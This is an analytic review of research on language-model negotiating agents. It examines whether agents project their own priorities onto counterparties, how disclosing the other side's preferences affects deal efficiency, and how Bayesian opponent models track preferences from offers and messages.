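Li and colleagues tested for projection by changing the point table of a reader who took no part in the negotiation, an analyst with a stake in deals of this kind. The analyst's table can change without contradicting anything in the transcript. If they had instead given one of the negotiators a new table and asked again, the table could have contradicted that negotiator's own messages. For example, if a tenant's agent has written that rent is its main concern and its new table gives rent only 10 points, the model may react to the contradiction.

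In the lease example, where the landlord's weights are 30 for rent, 10 for the move-in date and 60 for lease length, the test would go like this:

1. Give the analyst the transcript and a table that matches the landlord's weights, and ask what matters most to the landlord. This is the mirror version.
2. Give the analyst the same transcript with an inverted table, for example 30, 60 and 10, and ask the same question. This is the inverse version.
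3. Compare the two answers.

An analyst who relies only on the transcript gives the same answer in both versions. An analyst who projects their own priorities onto the other party correctly names lease length in the mirror version but wrongly names the move-in date in the inverse version.

The inverted table in step 2 is a guess because the paper does not explain how Li and colleagues built theirs. They could have reversed the ranking in several ways.

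| Reader | Top priority correct | Rank correlation with the true order | Compatible issue identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiator | 51.2% | 0.491 | 36.9% |
| Analyst, baseline | 53.8% | 0.501 | 35.0% |
| Analyst, mirror table | 66.6% | 0.554 | 34.1% |
| Analyst, inverse table | 51.6% | 0.435 | 35.3% |

Random guessing among five issues would identify the top priority 20% of the time. The mirror and inverse versions differ by 15.0 percentage points (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1). The transcripts were identical, so the difference must come from the payoff tables. It appeared for both seats and both assignments of models to seats, ranging from 13.8 to 17.5 points.

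Li and colleagues write that the reported top priority "moves by 15.0 percentage points", but the figure is a difference in accuracy. Of the 320 answers in each version, 213 were correct with the mirror table and 165 with the inverse table, so at least 48 answers changed. The number could be higher, because a switch from one wrong answer to another does not affect accuracy.

The estimated weights also moved, by 6.5 points on average. If this figure is the distance between the two sets of weights, it can't be negative, so a model whose answers vary slightly between runs would produce some distance even with an unchanged table. Asking the same question twice would have shown how much distance this variation produces. The difference in accuracy does not have this problem, because random changes are as likely to raise it as to lower it.

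### Why most of the shift lies above the baseline

The mirror table raised accuracy 12.8 points above the analyst baseline, while the inverse table lowered it by only 2.2. Both differences depend on which point table the baseline analyst had. Every probe included one, but the paper does not specify which the baseline used. If it was the table of the negotiator facing the partner, its top priority always differed from the partner's, because the scenario generator required this. The baseline reader's priorities would then also be dissimilar to the partner's, so we would expect accuracy close to that of the inverse version, and the small drop would not show that a dissimilar table does little harm.

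A small calculation shows what this would mean. Suppose the reader copies the top priority from its own table in a share p of cases, and otherwise answers from the transcript and is right in a share q. If the inverse table never ranks the partner's top priority first, then:

mirror accuracy: p + (1 − p) × q = 0.666

inverse accuracy: (1 − p) × q = 0.516

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p = 0.15, so q = 0.61. A reader with no table would be correct about 61% of the time, and a dissimilar table would lower its accuracy by 9 percentage points.

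But Li and colleagues believe the reader copies its table when the transcript leaves the answer open, rather than at random. If the reader would otherwise have guessed among the five issues in those cases, it would have been right a fifth of the time. A reader with no table would then score 51.6 + 15/5 = 54.6%, and the dissimilar table would lower its score by only 3 points.

Both accounts predict about 51.6% for a baseline analyst with a dissimilar table, which is close to the actual 53.8%. A reader with no table, or with a table that gives every issue 20 points, would help distinguish the two accounts, but none of the nine versions included one.

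On either account, most of the reader's mistakes have a cause other than projection. Without projection, the reader would still name the wrong top priority in about 39% to 45% of cases. Some of these mistakes may be unavoidable, because a short negotiation doesn't always reveal what matters most to each side, and half of the negotiators were free to mislead. The study has no estimate of how well an ideal reader could do with the same transcripts.

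The 6.5-point shift also gives a rough guess at λ, the weight on one's own preferences in the lease model. If a partner's weights are 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5, and the inverse table reverses them, the mirror and inverse tables are 40 points apart, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. If Li and colleagues measured distance this way, λ is about 6.5/40, or 0.16. The true figure would be lower, because random variation adds to the measured shift.

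In the lease example, that amount of projection would matter little. The tenant's agent would estimate the landlord's gain from the trade of a longer lease for a lower rent at 20 points instead of the true 30, so it would underrate the trade but still propose it. Projection of this size would hide only trades between issues that the two sides weight almost alike.

### A self or an anchor

The result shows that the reader's table affects its estimate, but not that the reader treats the table as a description of itself. The model has to estimate five weights from a prompt that already contains five, and it may move its estimates toward those numbers whoever they belong to. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) cites several studies in which language models relied on irrelevant information when making a judgment, an error known as anchoring.

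A control could separate the two explanations by showing the reader the same table, labeled as belonging to an unrelated person in another negotiation. If the estimates shifted just as much, the word "your" would not matter, and a warning against assuming that others share one's preferences would not address the cause. Removing the table from the prompt could help under either explanation.

The reader may also be partly justified in using its table. It has a stake in similar deals, so its preferences might be weak evidence of what people in such deals want. The rule for justified projection would let the reader give those preferences some weight if it expected a positive correlation, but nothing in the description of the probes suggests it had a reason to expect one.

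### Tone and seniority

Li and colleagues compared the effect of the reader's table with the effects of two changes to how the partner came across. For the first, a model rewrote the partner's messages to sound either assertive or accommodating. The offers stayed the same, and the researchers checked that the rewriting preserved every number. Readers identified the partner's top priority 52.5% of the time in the assertive version and 47.2% in the accommodating one, a difference of 5.3 points. They may have taken firmer wording as a clearer signal of the partner's priorities.

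In the other comparison, a label described the partner as senior or junior. Accuracy was 52.8% with either label, though the labels could still have changed individual answers in both directions. The estimated rankings were slightly less accurate with the senior label, by 0.021 in rank correlation.

Li and colleagues conclude that readers are not generally suggestible, because changing their own payoffs shifted their estimates much more than changing tone or status did. But the payoff change was as large as the design allows, from a table identical to the partner's to its inverse. The change in tone was much milder, and a stronger one might have had a larger effect.

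The seniority label did affect estimates of the partner's reservation value, raising them by 1.10 points for a senior partner. A negotiator could get at most 100 points, and the true reservation value was always 30. The estimates were off by 22.9 points on average, slightly worse than if the negotiators had answered 50 every time. The senior label raised the average error by 1.09 points, almost as much as it raised the estimates, so nearly all the estimates must have been too high. The negotiators seem to have thought that the partner needed about 53 points to accept a deal.

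Projection can't explain this error, because every negotiator's own reservation value was also 30, so projecting it would have given the right answer. The reader may not have seen its own reservation value, since the description of the probes doesn't list it among the information provided. An agent that makes this error will offer more than it has to.

### Deals compared with random ones

The agents reached a deal in 154 of the 160 negotiations. To judge these deals, Li and colleagues calculated how good the average deal is among all possible deals that would give both sides at least their reservation value.

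| Measure | Agents' deals | Average acceptable deal | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% | −1.1 to 0.9 points |
| Available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% | −5.1 to −2.4 points |
| Compatible issue at its best level | 23.4% | 24.8% | −8.0 to 5.6 points |

The agents' deals lost slightly less value than random acceptable deals would have. On the other two measures, the agents did no better than chance. Deception was not the main reason for the losses, since deals lost 19.5% of the joint value when agents had to be truthful and 21.6% when they could mislead, a difference that could be due to chance.

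The 0.7% is a single deal. A deal counts only if it is exactly on the frontier, and it can fall short in several ways. For example, one integrative issue may matter more to the buyer and the other more to the seller. If the agents settle on the middle level for both, they could still both gain if each conceded one level on the issue it cares less about. Agents who split every difference will therefore almost never reach the frontier.

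*From Chats to Markets* used a looser measure that counts any deal within 5% of the frontier. By that measure, its agents reached the frontier far more often, yet they left 33% to 43% of the possible joint surplus unclaimed, compared with 20.5% in this experiment. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the figures show that the share of deals on the frontier is a poor guide to how much value agents lose.

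### Missing an issue on which both sides agree

Of the 154 deals, 118 (76.6%) missed the best level on the compatible issue. This rate sounds worse than it is, because it includes deals only one level away from the best. If points rise evenly across the five levels, those deals still give both sides three-quarters of the points on that issue. Still, every deal that misses the best level is off the frontier, because moving to that level would help both sides.

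Projection is an unlikely explanation. Both sides want the same outcome on a compatible issue, so an agent that projects its own preferred outcome onto the other side is right. An agent that projects only how important the issue is has no reason to misjudge which outcome the other side prefers.

The miss is also odd because two agents that maximized only their own points, with no information about each other's preferences, would each propose their own best level. That level is the same for both, so they would agree at once. For any other deal, at least one agent must have proposed a level that was worse for itself.

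One reason to do so is assumed opposition, the belief that the other side wants the opposite outcome. In the lease, the tenant's agent might offer a July start as a concession, hoping for a lower rent in return. But the landlord would also have preferred June, so both lose points. Li and colleagues call the missed deals "the signature of the incompatibility bias", which is the name for this error in human negotiators.

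Assumed opposition and projected importance are different mistakes, and they have different effects on what an agent would report:

| What the agent assumes | Estimate of what matters most | Estimate of the preferred outcome on a compatible issue | Estimate of the preferred outcome on an opposed issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other side weights the issues as I do | Follows the agent's own weights | Not affected | Not affected |
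| The other side wants the outcome I want | Not affected | Right | Wrong |
| The other side wants the opposite outcome | Not affected | Wrong | Right |

An agent that makes the mistakes in the first and last rows together has the fixed-sum expectation found in people.

The payoff swap gives good evidence for the first row but little for the others, because almost the same share of readers identified the compatible issue with the mirror table (34.1%) as with the inverse table (35.3%). If the swap changed only the weights, we would expect this whether or not the readers assumed opposition. The paper doesn't make clear whether the swap also changed which levels the reader preferred. It also doesn't report how often readers listed other issues as compatible by mistake, so the 34% and 35% could reflect either an ability to spot agreement or a habit of listing several issues.

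A similar test could measure assumed opposition directly. The experimenter would keep the reader's weights fixed, change its preferred level on one issue, and ask the reader which level its partner prefers. The reader would be projecting if its answer moved in the same direction as its own preference, and assuming opposition if the answer moved in the opposite direction.

Other explanations for the missed deals don't involve beliefs about the other side. An agent might propose middle levels on every issue because negotiations in its training text usually end in compromise, or it might misread its own table. The transcripts contain every proposal, so a researcher could find where an agent first moved away from the level that was best for both sides and read the accompanying message. Li and colleagues do not report such an analysis.

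Some language models do find shared interests. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, had older models bargain against copies of themselves over a single compatible issue. When two copies of GPT-4 reached a deal, they got 99% of the possible points on average, while copies of Anthropic's claude-2 got 61%. But the GPT-4 copies reached a deal in only 58% of the games, and with only one issue, neither side could trade a concession on it for something else.

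### What each side thinks the other believes

In the last version of the probe, the reader took a negotiator's place and said what its partner believed the negotiator's top priority was. Li and colleagues compared this answer with the belief the partner had reported in its own probe. The two matched 72.5% of the time, although the partner's belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that agents track the conversation better than they track the preferences behind it.

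The negotiator's answer also matched its own true top priority 68.8% of the time. Together, the three percentages imply that the negotiator predicted the partner's belief at least 90% of the time when that belief was correct, and predicted the particular mistake between 44% and 54% of the time when it was wrong. The second rate is well above chance, but Li and colleagues overstate it by claiming that agents remain accurate when the partner is wrong.

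Another, simpler explanation for the agreement is that the same model answered for both sides, so the negotiator was in effect predicting how another copy of itself had read the same transcript. Two copies are likely to make the same mistakes. If different models had answered for the two sides, the agreement might have been much lower.

The readers' confidence was of little use for spotting errors. It ranged only from 0.35 to 0.65, averaging 0.537 when they identified the top priority correctly and 0.520 when they did not. The average level was about right, since readers identified the top priority in roughly 54% of these probes. But a developer could not use low confidence to decide when an agent should ask the other side a question, because confidence varied so little.

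### Limits of the study

The paper does not name the two model families or the model that read the transcripts, which matters because related abilities have changed quickly. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models on a game in which they had to work out what other players knew. When they could not reason before acting, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while some newer ones matched human players. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect. The game tests whether models can work out what others know, not what they want, which Ackerman leaves as an open question. Still, a reader model's age and whether it reasoned first could strongly affect projection, and neither is known for this study.

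All the evidence about beliefs also comes from one reader. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say the obvious replication would use a second reader. They also say they are releasing their code, but the paper has no link to it and gives the content of the probes without their exact wording. An independent team would therefore have to rebuild much of the test.

The intervals are probably too narrow. Li and colleagues treated the 160 negotiations as independent, but each scenario appears four times with the same weights. In the worst case, where those four negotiations always give the same result, the intervals should be twice as wide. The interval for the payoff swap would then run from about 7 to 23 points and still exclude zero, but the interval for the effect of tone would include zero.

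A model's answers about the other side may differ from whatever guides its offers. Davidson and colleagues compared the two by asking models which offers the other side would accept, just before the models made their own offers. Between 61% and 92% of the offers were consistent with the answers, depending on the model. In Ackerman's game, models without reasoning answered questions about a teammate's false belief almost perfectly, but chose the right action in only 64% of the cases that depended on telling true beliefs from false ones. A reader that projects when asked about priorities might therefore project either more or less when it makes an offer.

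It is also unclear whether better estimates would have led to better deals. Li and colleagues split the negotiations in half by how accurately the agents had judged each other. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of the joint value, and the less accurate half lost 21.3%. The more accurate half also reached the best level on the compatible issue more often (26.7% versus 18.8%). These are only correlations, and the agents gave their estimates after negotiating.

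### When a similar reader makes a benchmark look better

Readers given the mirror table were right 66.6% of the time, although they had learned nothing more about the partner. A benchmark will therefore overstate how well a model understands people if the model's preferences happen to match theirs. If half of the partners shared the reader's priorities and half had inverted ones, this reader would score about 59%.

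The mix of partners in a benchmark could change which model scores higher. Suppose another model ignores its own table and is right 60% of the time. It would score lower than the reader in this study on a benchmark of similar partners (60% to 66.6%) but higher on one of dissimilar partners (60% to 51.6%). A company that chose its negotiating agent by the first benchmark would pick the one that does worse against counterparties with different priorities, where trading one issue for another can gain the most.

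Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar and with opposed preferences. This is easy when the researcher assigns the preferences. It is harder in a benchmark that assigns the model no payoffs, because the relevant similarity is then between the characters' preferences and the model's trained leanings, which the researcher would have to measure first.

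## What happens when agents are told the other side's priorities

If agents miss good deals because they misjudge the counterparty's priorities, telling them the true priorities should help, because they no longer have to guess based on their own. Cosentino and colleagues tested this in simulated car sales. They measured how accurate the agents' beliefs were and how much the deals were worth. They didn't measure projection, because they didn't check whether an agent's wrong beliefs resembled its own priorities.

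### Ten terms and a ranked list

A buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, car model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. A program randomly assigns each side private weights for these terms. Each side's role determines the direction of some preferences, so the buyer always wants a lower price and the seller a higher one. For terms such as model and colour, each side has one preferred option, which may match the other side's.

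Cosentino and colleagues score each side's deal on a scale from 0, the worst contract within that side's permitted limits, to 1, its ideal contract. A score of 0 also serves as the side's reservation value.

An informed agent also receives a list of the counterparty's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible, but without the numerical weights. For example, the list might mark a low price and a sedan as critical to the buyer. Instructions below the list tell the agent to use it for its own gain and never to concede an item without getting something in return.

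The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, giving the list to neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played both roles, and the researchers then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest current systems.

### What the agents believed

Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. Another language model read this reasoning and recorded every preference the agent attributed to the counterparty. A recorded preference counted as correct if it concerned one of the counterparty's five most important features and had the right direction.

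Informed agents reached an accuracy of about 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, with buyers getting there sooner than sellers. Their prompts listed the other side's priorities, so this mostly shows that they read the list and used it in their reasoning. Before making any offer, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service, which were the seller's actual top three priorities. Uninformed agents also stayed above chance, which may be partly due to the roles, because any buyer can guess that a seller wants a higher price.

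The same records could be used to test for projection. The program drew the two sides' weights independently, so an agent's own priorities carry no information about the counterparty's beyond what the roles reveal. If uninformed agents' mistakes tended to match their own priorities, that would suggest projection. The evidence would be weaker than that from the payoff swap by Li and colleagues, though, because an agent's priorities also affect what the two sides discuss.

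### What the deals were worth

| Who received the list | Buyer's value | Seller's value | Joint value | Talks without a deal | Joint value, counting failed talks as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.97 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.99 |

Joint value rose from 1.096 to 1.148 when each side was told the other's priorities. When only the seller was told, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016.

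The last column recalculates the averages with failed talks counted as zero. The published averages seem to cover only completed deals, because their standard errors are too small to include zeros for the failures. More talks failed when only the seller had the list. After the recalculation, the buyer's average is almost the same with an informed seller (0.56) as without one (0.57), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. However, the failure rate is uncertain. When Cosentino and colleagues reran the uninformed condition for a second experiment, only 5% of talks failed. With DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller did not increase failures, and the buyer's gain remains after the same correction.

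Cosentino and colleagues argue that an informed agent bargaining strategically would push the counterparty down to the least it would accept. That standard seems too demanding, because an agent that knows what the other side wants can see which trades are possible but can't force the other side to accept a small share of the gains. A fairer test is whether agents do better with the list of the other side's priorities than without it, and they didn't clearly do so in either role. Informed buyers gained 0.016 with Qwen and lost 0.013 with DeepSeek-R1, and both differences could be due to chance.

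Disclosure made the deals more efficient. In the second experiment, giving each side a list of the other's priorities cut the average distance from the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen, and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek-R1.

The lease example shows how a deal can become more efficient while a party loses, even though its agent correctly understands the other side's priorities. The draft lease, at $2,000 for 12 months, is worth 50 points to the tenant and 40 to the landlord. The tenant's agent then learns that the landlord cares most about a long lease. If it offers 24 months in return for a rent of $1,800, each side gains 30 points. If it offers 24 months at the same rent, the landlord gains 60 points and the tenant loses 20, although joint value rises from 90 to 130 and the deal is on the Pareto frontier.

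A bad deal doesn't prove that the agent misjudged the counterparty's priorities. A better estimate of those priorities can help the counterparty more than the agent's principal if the agent uses it to please the counterparty.

### Concessions and what they earned

To see whether agents got anything in return for their concessions, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one, using two measures:

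- The concession measure adds up how far the agent moved towards what it believed the counterparty wanted, over all the features it had mentioned in its reasoning about the counterparty.
- The own-gain measure averages how far the agent moved towards its own preferred outcome on its most important features.

When Qwen agents made a concession, their own gain was usually near zero or negative. If only one side was told the other's priorities, that side tended to get the least in return. Qwen sellers generally moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers held back. With DeepSeek-R1, both buyers and sellers were accommodating.

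The own-gain measure can make a good trade look like a one-sided concession. Suppose the tenant's agent opens with its ideal lease, $1,800 for 12 months, and then offers $1,800 for 24 months. It has conceded on length, so its gain over its own last offer is zero or negative. Yet this is the efficient lease, which gives the tenant 80 points and the landlord 70. An agent that starts from its ideal can only move away from it, so low own gain is normal in bargaining. The difference in own gain between informed and uninformed agents is more informative than the low figures themselves.

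The final contracts are stronger evidence that sellers gave up terms they preferred for little in return. When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service plan, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior received almost the same price as those who kept it, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

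The opening price also seems to have influenced the outcome. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was closely related to the first price either side proposed, and only weakly related to how much each side cared about price. In an efficient deal, a buyer who cares a lot about price should usually pay less and give up something else. The researchers attribute the pattern to anchoring, but they did not assign the opening prices, so they can't rule out other causes.

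The prompts may have encouraged agents to give in. Both sides' prompts included the line "Making a deal is important!" and the instruction that any deal above the reservation value was better than none. The reservation value was so low that almost any contract met that condition. An agent instructed to bargain hard might have used the list differently.

### Requiring a trade with every offer

In the second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues asked agents to fill in a trade plan before each offer. Agents had to name a feature to concede, a feature to demand in return, and a package of the form "I'll give them ___ IF they give me ___".

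| Condition | Distance from frontier, Qwen | Failed talks, Qwen | Distance from frontier, DeepSeek-R1 | Failed talks, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list, no plan | 0.084 | 5% | 0.109 | 8% |
| No list, with plan | 0.095 | 5% | 0.120 | 7% |
| Both have list, no plan | 0.053 | 13% | 0.074 | 11% |
| Both have list, with plan | 0.058 | 20% | 0.066 | 13% |

The plan made no clear difference to efficiency, whether or not the agents had the list. This may be because one sensible exchange can undo another, as happened in one transcript. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

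More extensive help has worked for some models. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of identical models negotiate a job offer with several issues. Some agents had software that kept a record of the negotiation, prompted them to infer the other side's preferences, and set goals and tactics for each round. With this help, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 80.0% to 90.3% of the greatest possible joint gain, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 75.4% to 86.0%. GPT-5 already reached 96.0% without it and showed no detectable improvement.

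Unlike the trade plan, this looks beyond a single offer. The software combined better inference with better planning, so these gains don't show which of the two the weaker models lacked. GPT-5's score shows that some models find efficient deals without help, at least in this scenario.

### Rankings and exact values with newer models

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested disclosure on ten more recent models. In one of their games, two copies of a model trade two resources, and each holds plenty of what the other prefers. The agents learn the other side's exact value for each resource, only its ranking of the resources, or nothing about its values. The table shows the share of the maximum joint gain that four of the models achieved with the ranking and with exact values.

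| Model | Ranking | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Telling agents the other side's exact values, rather than only its rankings, helped some models and hurt others. For GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, exact values lowered the joint gain and led to more offers that raised the proposer's gain by less than they reduced the other side's. In one negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the agents knew only the rankings and swapped two units of each resource, which was the best possible trade. With exact values, one agent gave up one unit and received two, which increased its own gain but reduced the joint gain by a quarter.

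Unlike the sellers in the car experiment, these agents used what they knew for their own benefit. But the trading game is much simpler, and both sides always had the same information, so it can't show whether knowing more than the other side is an advantage.

The results also matter to a principal deciding how much its agent should reveal. The informed sellers in the car experiment did not manage to exploit the buyers, but a stronger model might. Revealing a ranking seems safer than revealing exact values, since a ranking can be enough to find a good trade and gives the other side less information about how much it can demand.

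### Knowing the other side's limit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested one-sided information about reservation prices, not priorities. Two copies of a model haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The table shows the share of the available gain each role received when neither side knew the other's reservation price, and when only that role knew it.

| Model | Seller: neither knows | Seller: only seller knows | Buyer: neither knows | Buyer: only buyer knows |
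|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.3% | 28.7% | 52.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.8% | 28.1% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% | 32.7% | 49.0% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.6% | 41.7% | 40.4% | 34.5% |

In all ten comparisons, agents did worse when they alone knew the other side's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed side conceded towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening offers. When both sides knew both limits, the models split the gain fairly evenly. Perhaps an agent that knows both limits aims for a fair split, while an uninformed opponent starts from an extreme position.

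In another experiment, accurate information about the other side helped some models much more than others. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models negotiate a price with a program that followed fixed rules. It measured how far each model fell short of a near-optimal strategy, and how much of that gap closed when the model received more information about the program's reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance. Claude Opus 4.6 closed 18% of the gap when it received the best estimate that the evidence allowed, and another 53% when it received the true values. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the estimate, but with the true values it did slightly better than the near-optimal strategy. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, still had 98% of its gap left with the true values.

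The two studies may have reached different results because their opponents differed. The program conceded according to its rules, whereas the opponents in the haggling experiment were language models that could hold out for more. But both studies involved only price, so neither shows whether an agent can use knowledge of the other side's priorities to find a trade between issues.

### Using a stated belief

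Some models can act on another party's preferences when one message is enough. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a task in which a model must persuade a simple program to choose a particular proposal. The model either is given the program's preferences and only has to explain how the proposal fits them, or has to ask about them first. In an earlier study with the same two conditions, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview was almost perfect when given the preferences but did poorly when it had to discover them, so the missing information was the main obstacle in this task. A negotiator also has to get something in return, which makes the same knowledge harder to use well.

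In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) distinguished more directly between having a belief and using it. In simple repeated games, they estimated a model's belief about its opponent's strategy from its internal activity, then calculated the best move if that belief were right. Playing that move would have earned more than the model's actual move in about 95% of games. Putting the belief into the prompt changed the models' moves but did not reliably raise their scores. The beliefs concerned the opponent's strategy rather than its preferences, and the models were fairly small.

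The same calculation would work in a negotiation. After each turn, a researcher could ask the tenant's agent to estimate the landlord's weights, then work out the best package for the tenant that a landlord with those weights would accept. If the agent's offer was worse for the tenant, the agent made poor use of its estimate. If the offer matched the package but the real landlord refused it, the estimate was probably wrong.

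## Estimating the other side from its offers and words: Bayesian tracking and training

Outside the disclosure experiments, an agent usually has to infer the counterparty's priorities from offers and messages. It can use an opponent model, which is an explicit estimate of the counterparty's preferences, updated during the negotiation. One kind of opponent model lists possible preferences and uses Bayes's rule to update their probabilities as evidence comes in. Another kind is a language model that researchers have trained on negotiations where they know the counterparty's actual preferences.

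The studies of both kinds measure how accurate the estimates are, not how much the agent projects. None of them is a payoff-swap test.

### Keeping a list of possible preferences

Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues combined Bayes's rule with a language model in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*. Their method starts from a list of possible preference profiles for the counterparty. Each profile specifies how much each issue matters to the counterparty and which outcomes it prefers.

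For offers, the method assumes that negotiators start with high demands and concede over time. This gives a target value for each round. An offer supports a profile if the offer's value to the counterparty, calculated from that profile, is close to the target:

likelihood of the offer ∝ exp(−(value − target)² / 2σ²)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and σ is how far offers typically stray from the target.

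For messages, a language model first converts the text into signals, such as "prefers a long lease" or "cares about length more than rent". The likelihood of a signal that an issue matters is that issue's share of the weights in the profile, a rule called Luce's choice axiom. A landlord with a weight of 60 out of 100 on lease length would therefore send the signal "length matters" with probability 0.6. The update multiplies everything together:

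new probability ∝ old probability × likelihood of the offer × likelihood of the signal

The method then scales the results so that they sum to 1.

### Projection as a starting belief

Suppose the tenant's agent in the lease example considers only two profiles for the landlord. The tenant-like profile has the tenant's weights of 50 for rent, 30 for the move-in date and 20 for lease length. The landlord profile has the landlord's true weights of 30, 10 and 60. In both profiles, the landlord wants a high rent, a June start and a long lease.

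The landlord writes that length matters. This signal has a likelihood of 0.6 under the landlord profile and 0.2 under the tenant-like one. If the agent began with both profiles equally probable, the landlord profile rises to:

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

An agent that projects starts with most of its belief on the tenant-like profile. If it assigns 0.8 to that profile and 0.2 to the landlord profile, the same signal raises the landlord profile only to 0.43, and a second one raises it to 0.69.

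The agent's average estimate is then the mixture from the first section, with λ equal to the probability of the tenant-like profile. This lets us calculate when the agent would offer the longer lease in return for the lower rent:

| Signals that length matters | Landlord profile, from an even start | Landlord profile, from a projecting start | λ, from a projecting start | Landlord's estimated gain from the trade |
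|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −18 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.57 | −4 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.31 | +12 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.13 | +22 |

The projecting agent needs two signals before it sees that the trade would help the landlord. This kind of projection only delays the right estimate, unless the agent starts by giving the landlord profile zero probability, in which case no amount of evidence will correct it. A stronger starting belief causes a longer delay. At 0.99 to 0.01, the landlord profile becomes the more probable one only after five signals.

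Bayes's rule corrects a bad starting belief only if the agent reads the signals correctly, so projection does more damage if it also affects that reading. Suppose the landlord writes, "We need steady income," which could be about the rent or about a long lease. An interpreter that has just read the tenant's priorities might record it as "rent matters", a signal that is more likely under the tenant-like profile (0.5) than under the landlord profile (0.3). The probability of the landlord profile then falls from 0.20 to 0.13, and each further misreading lowers it again.

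### What offers and statements can get wrong

Offers can also be misread, because a wrong assumption about how fast the landlord concedes can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the landlord proposes $1,800 for 24 months from June, which gives the landlord 70 points under the landlord profile and 50 under the tenant-like one. If σ is 20 and the method assumes that the landlord is still aiming for 70 points, the offer is 1.65 times as likely under the landlord profile. If it instead assumes that the landlord has already come down to 50, the offer is 1.65 times as likely under the tenant-like profile. Konishi and colleagues note that other models of how people make offers could replace this one.

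The method also assumes that statements are broadly truthful. Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a reliability parameter but have not yet built it. In the lease example, suppose the agent thinks any statement has an even chance of being honest, and that a dishonest landlord names one of the three issues at random. The likelihood of "length matters" is then 0.47 under the landlord profile and 0.27 under the tenant-like one. Each signal now favours the landlord profile by 1.75 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, so the projecting agent needs three signals instead of two.

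The method also simplifies by multiplying the evidence from an offer and its message as though they were independent. A landlord who offers a lower rent for a longer lease will often write in the same turn that lease length matters. The agent then counts nearly the same evidence twice and becomes too confident.

### Six parties and a sports park

Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dispute over building a sports park. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, played all six parties: the developer SportCo, the tourism department, an environmental group, a union, neighbouring cities and the mayor. They had 24 rounds to settle five issues. Of the 720 possible deals, only 3 were acceptable to everyone. Another 18 were acceptable to five parties, including SportCo and the tourism department, which could each veto a deal.

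The list of profiles covered all 120 rankings of the issues and 720 combinations of preferences over the options. The researchers ran 500 negotiations with each method. In some versions only SportCo, which led the talks, estimated the others' preferences, and in others all six parties did.

| Method | Everyone agreed, only SportCo estimating | Everyone agreed, all estimating | At least five agreed, all estimating |
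|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, offers and words | 46% | 62% | 89% |
| Bayesian, offers only | 45% | 56% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 writes the estimate directly | 40% | 32% | 69% |

Without any explicit estimate, everyone agreed in 37% of negotiations and at least five parties agreed in 76%.

Most of the improvement came from tracking offers, which needs no language model to interpret the messages. Also tracking words raised full agreement from 56% to 62%, a borderline difference that could be due to chance with 500 runs each, and slightly lowered the share of deals with at least five parties. With every method, somebody proposed an acceptable deal at some point in nearly all negotiations, so the parties' main difficulty was settling on one.

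The full method was only slightly more accurate than direct estimation. Konishi and colleagues compared SportCo's estimates with the true points for each option and averaged the squared errors, which came to 159 for the full method, 163 for direct estimates and 189 for offers only. These correspond to typical errors of 12.6, 12.8 and 13.7 points.

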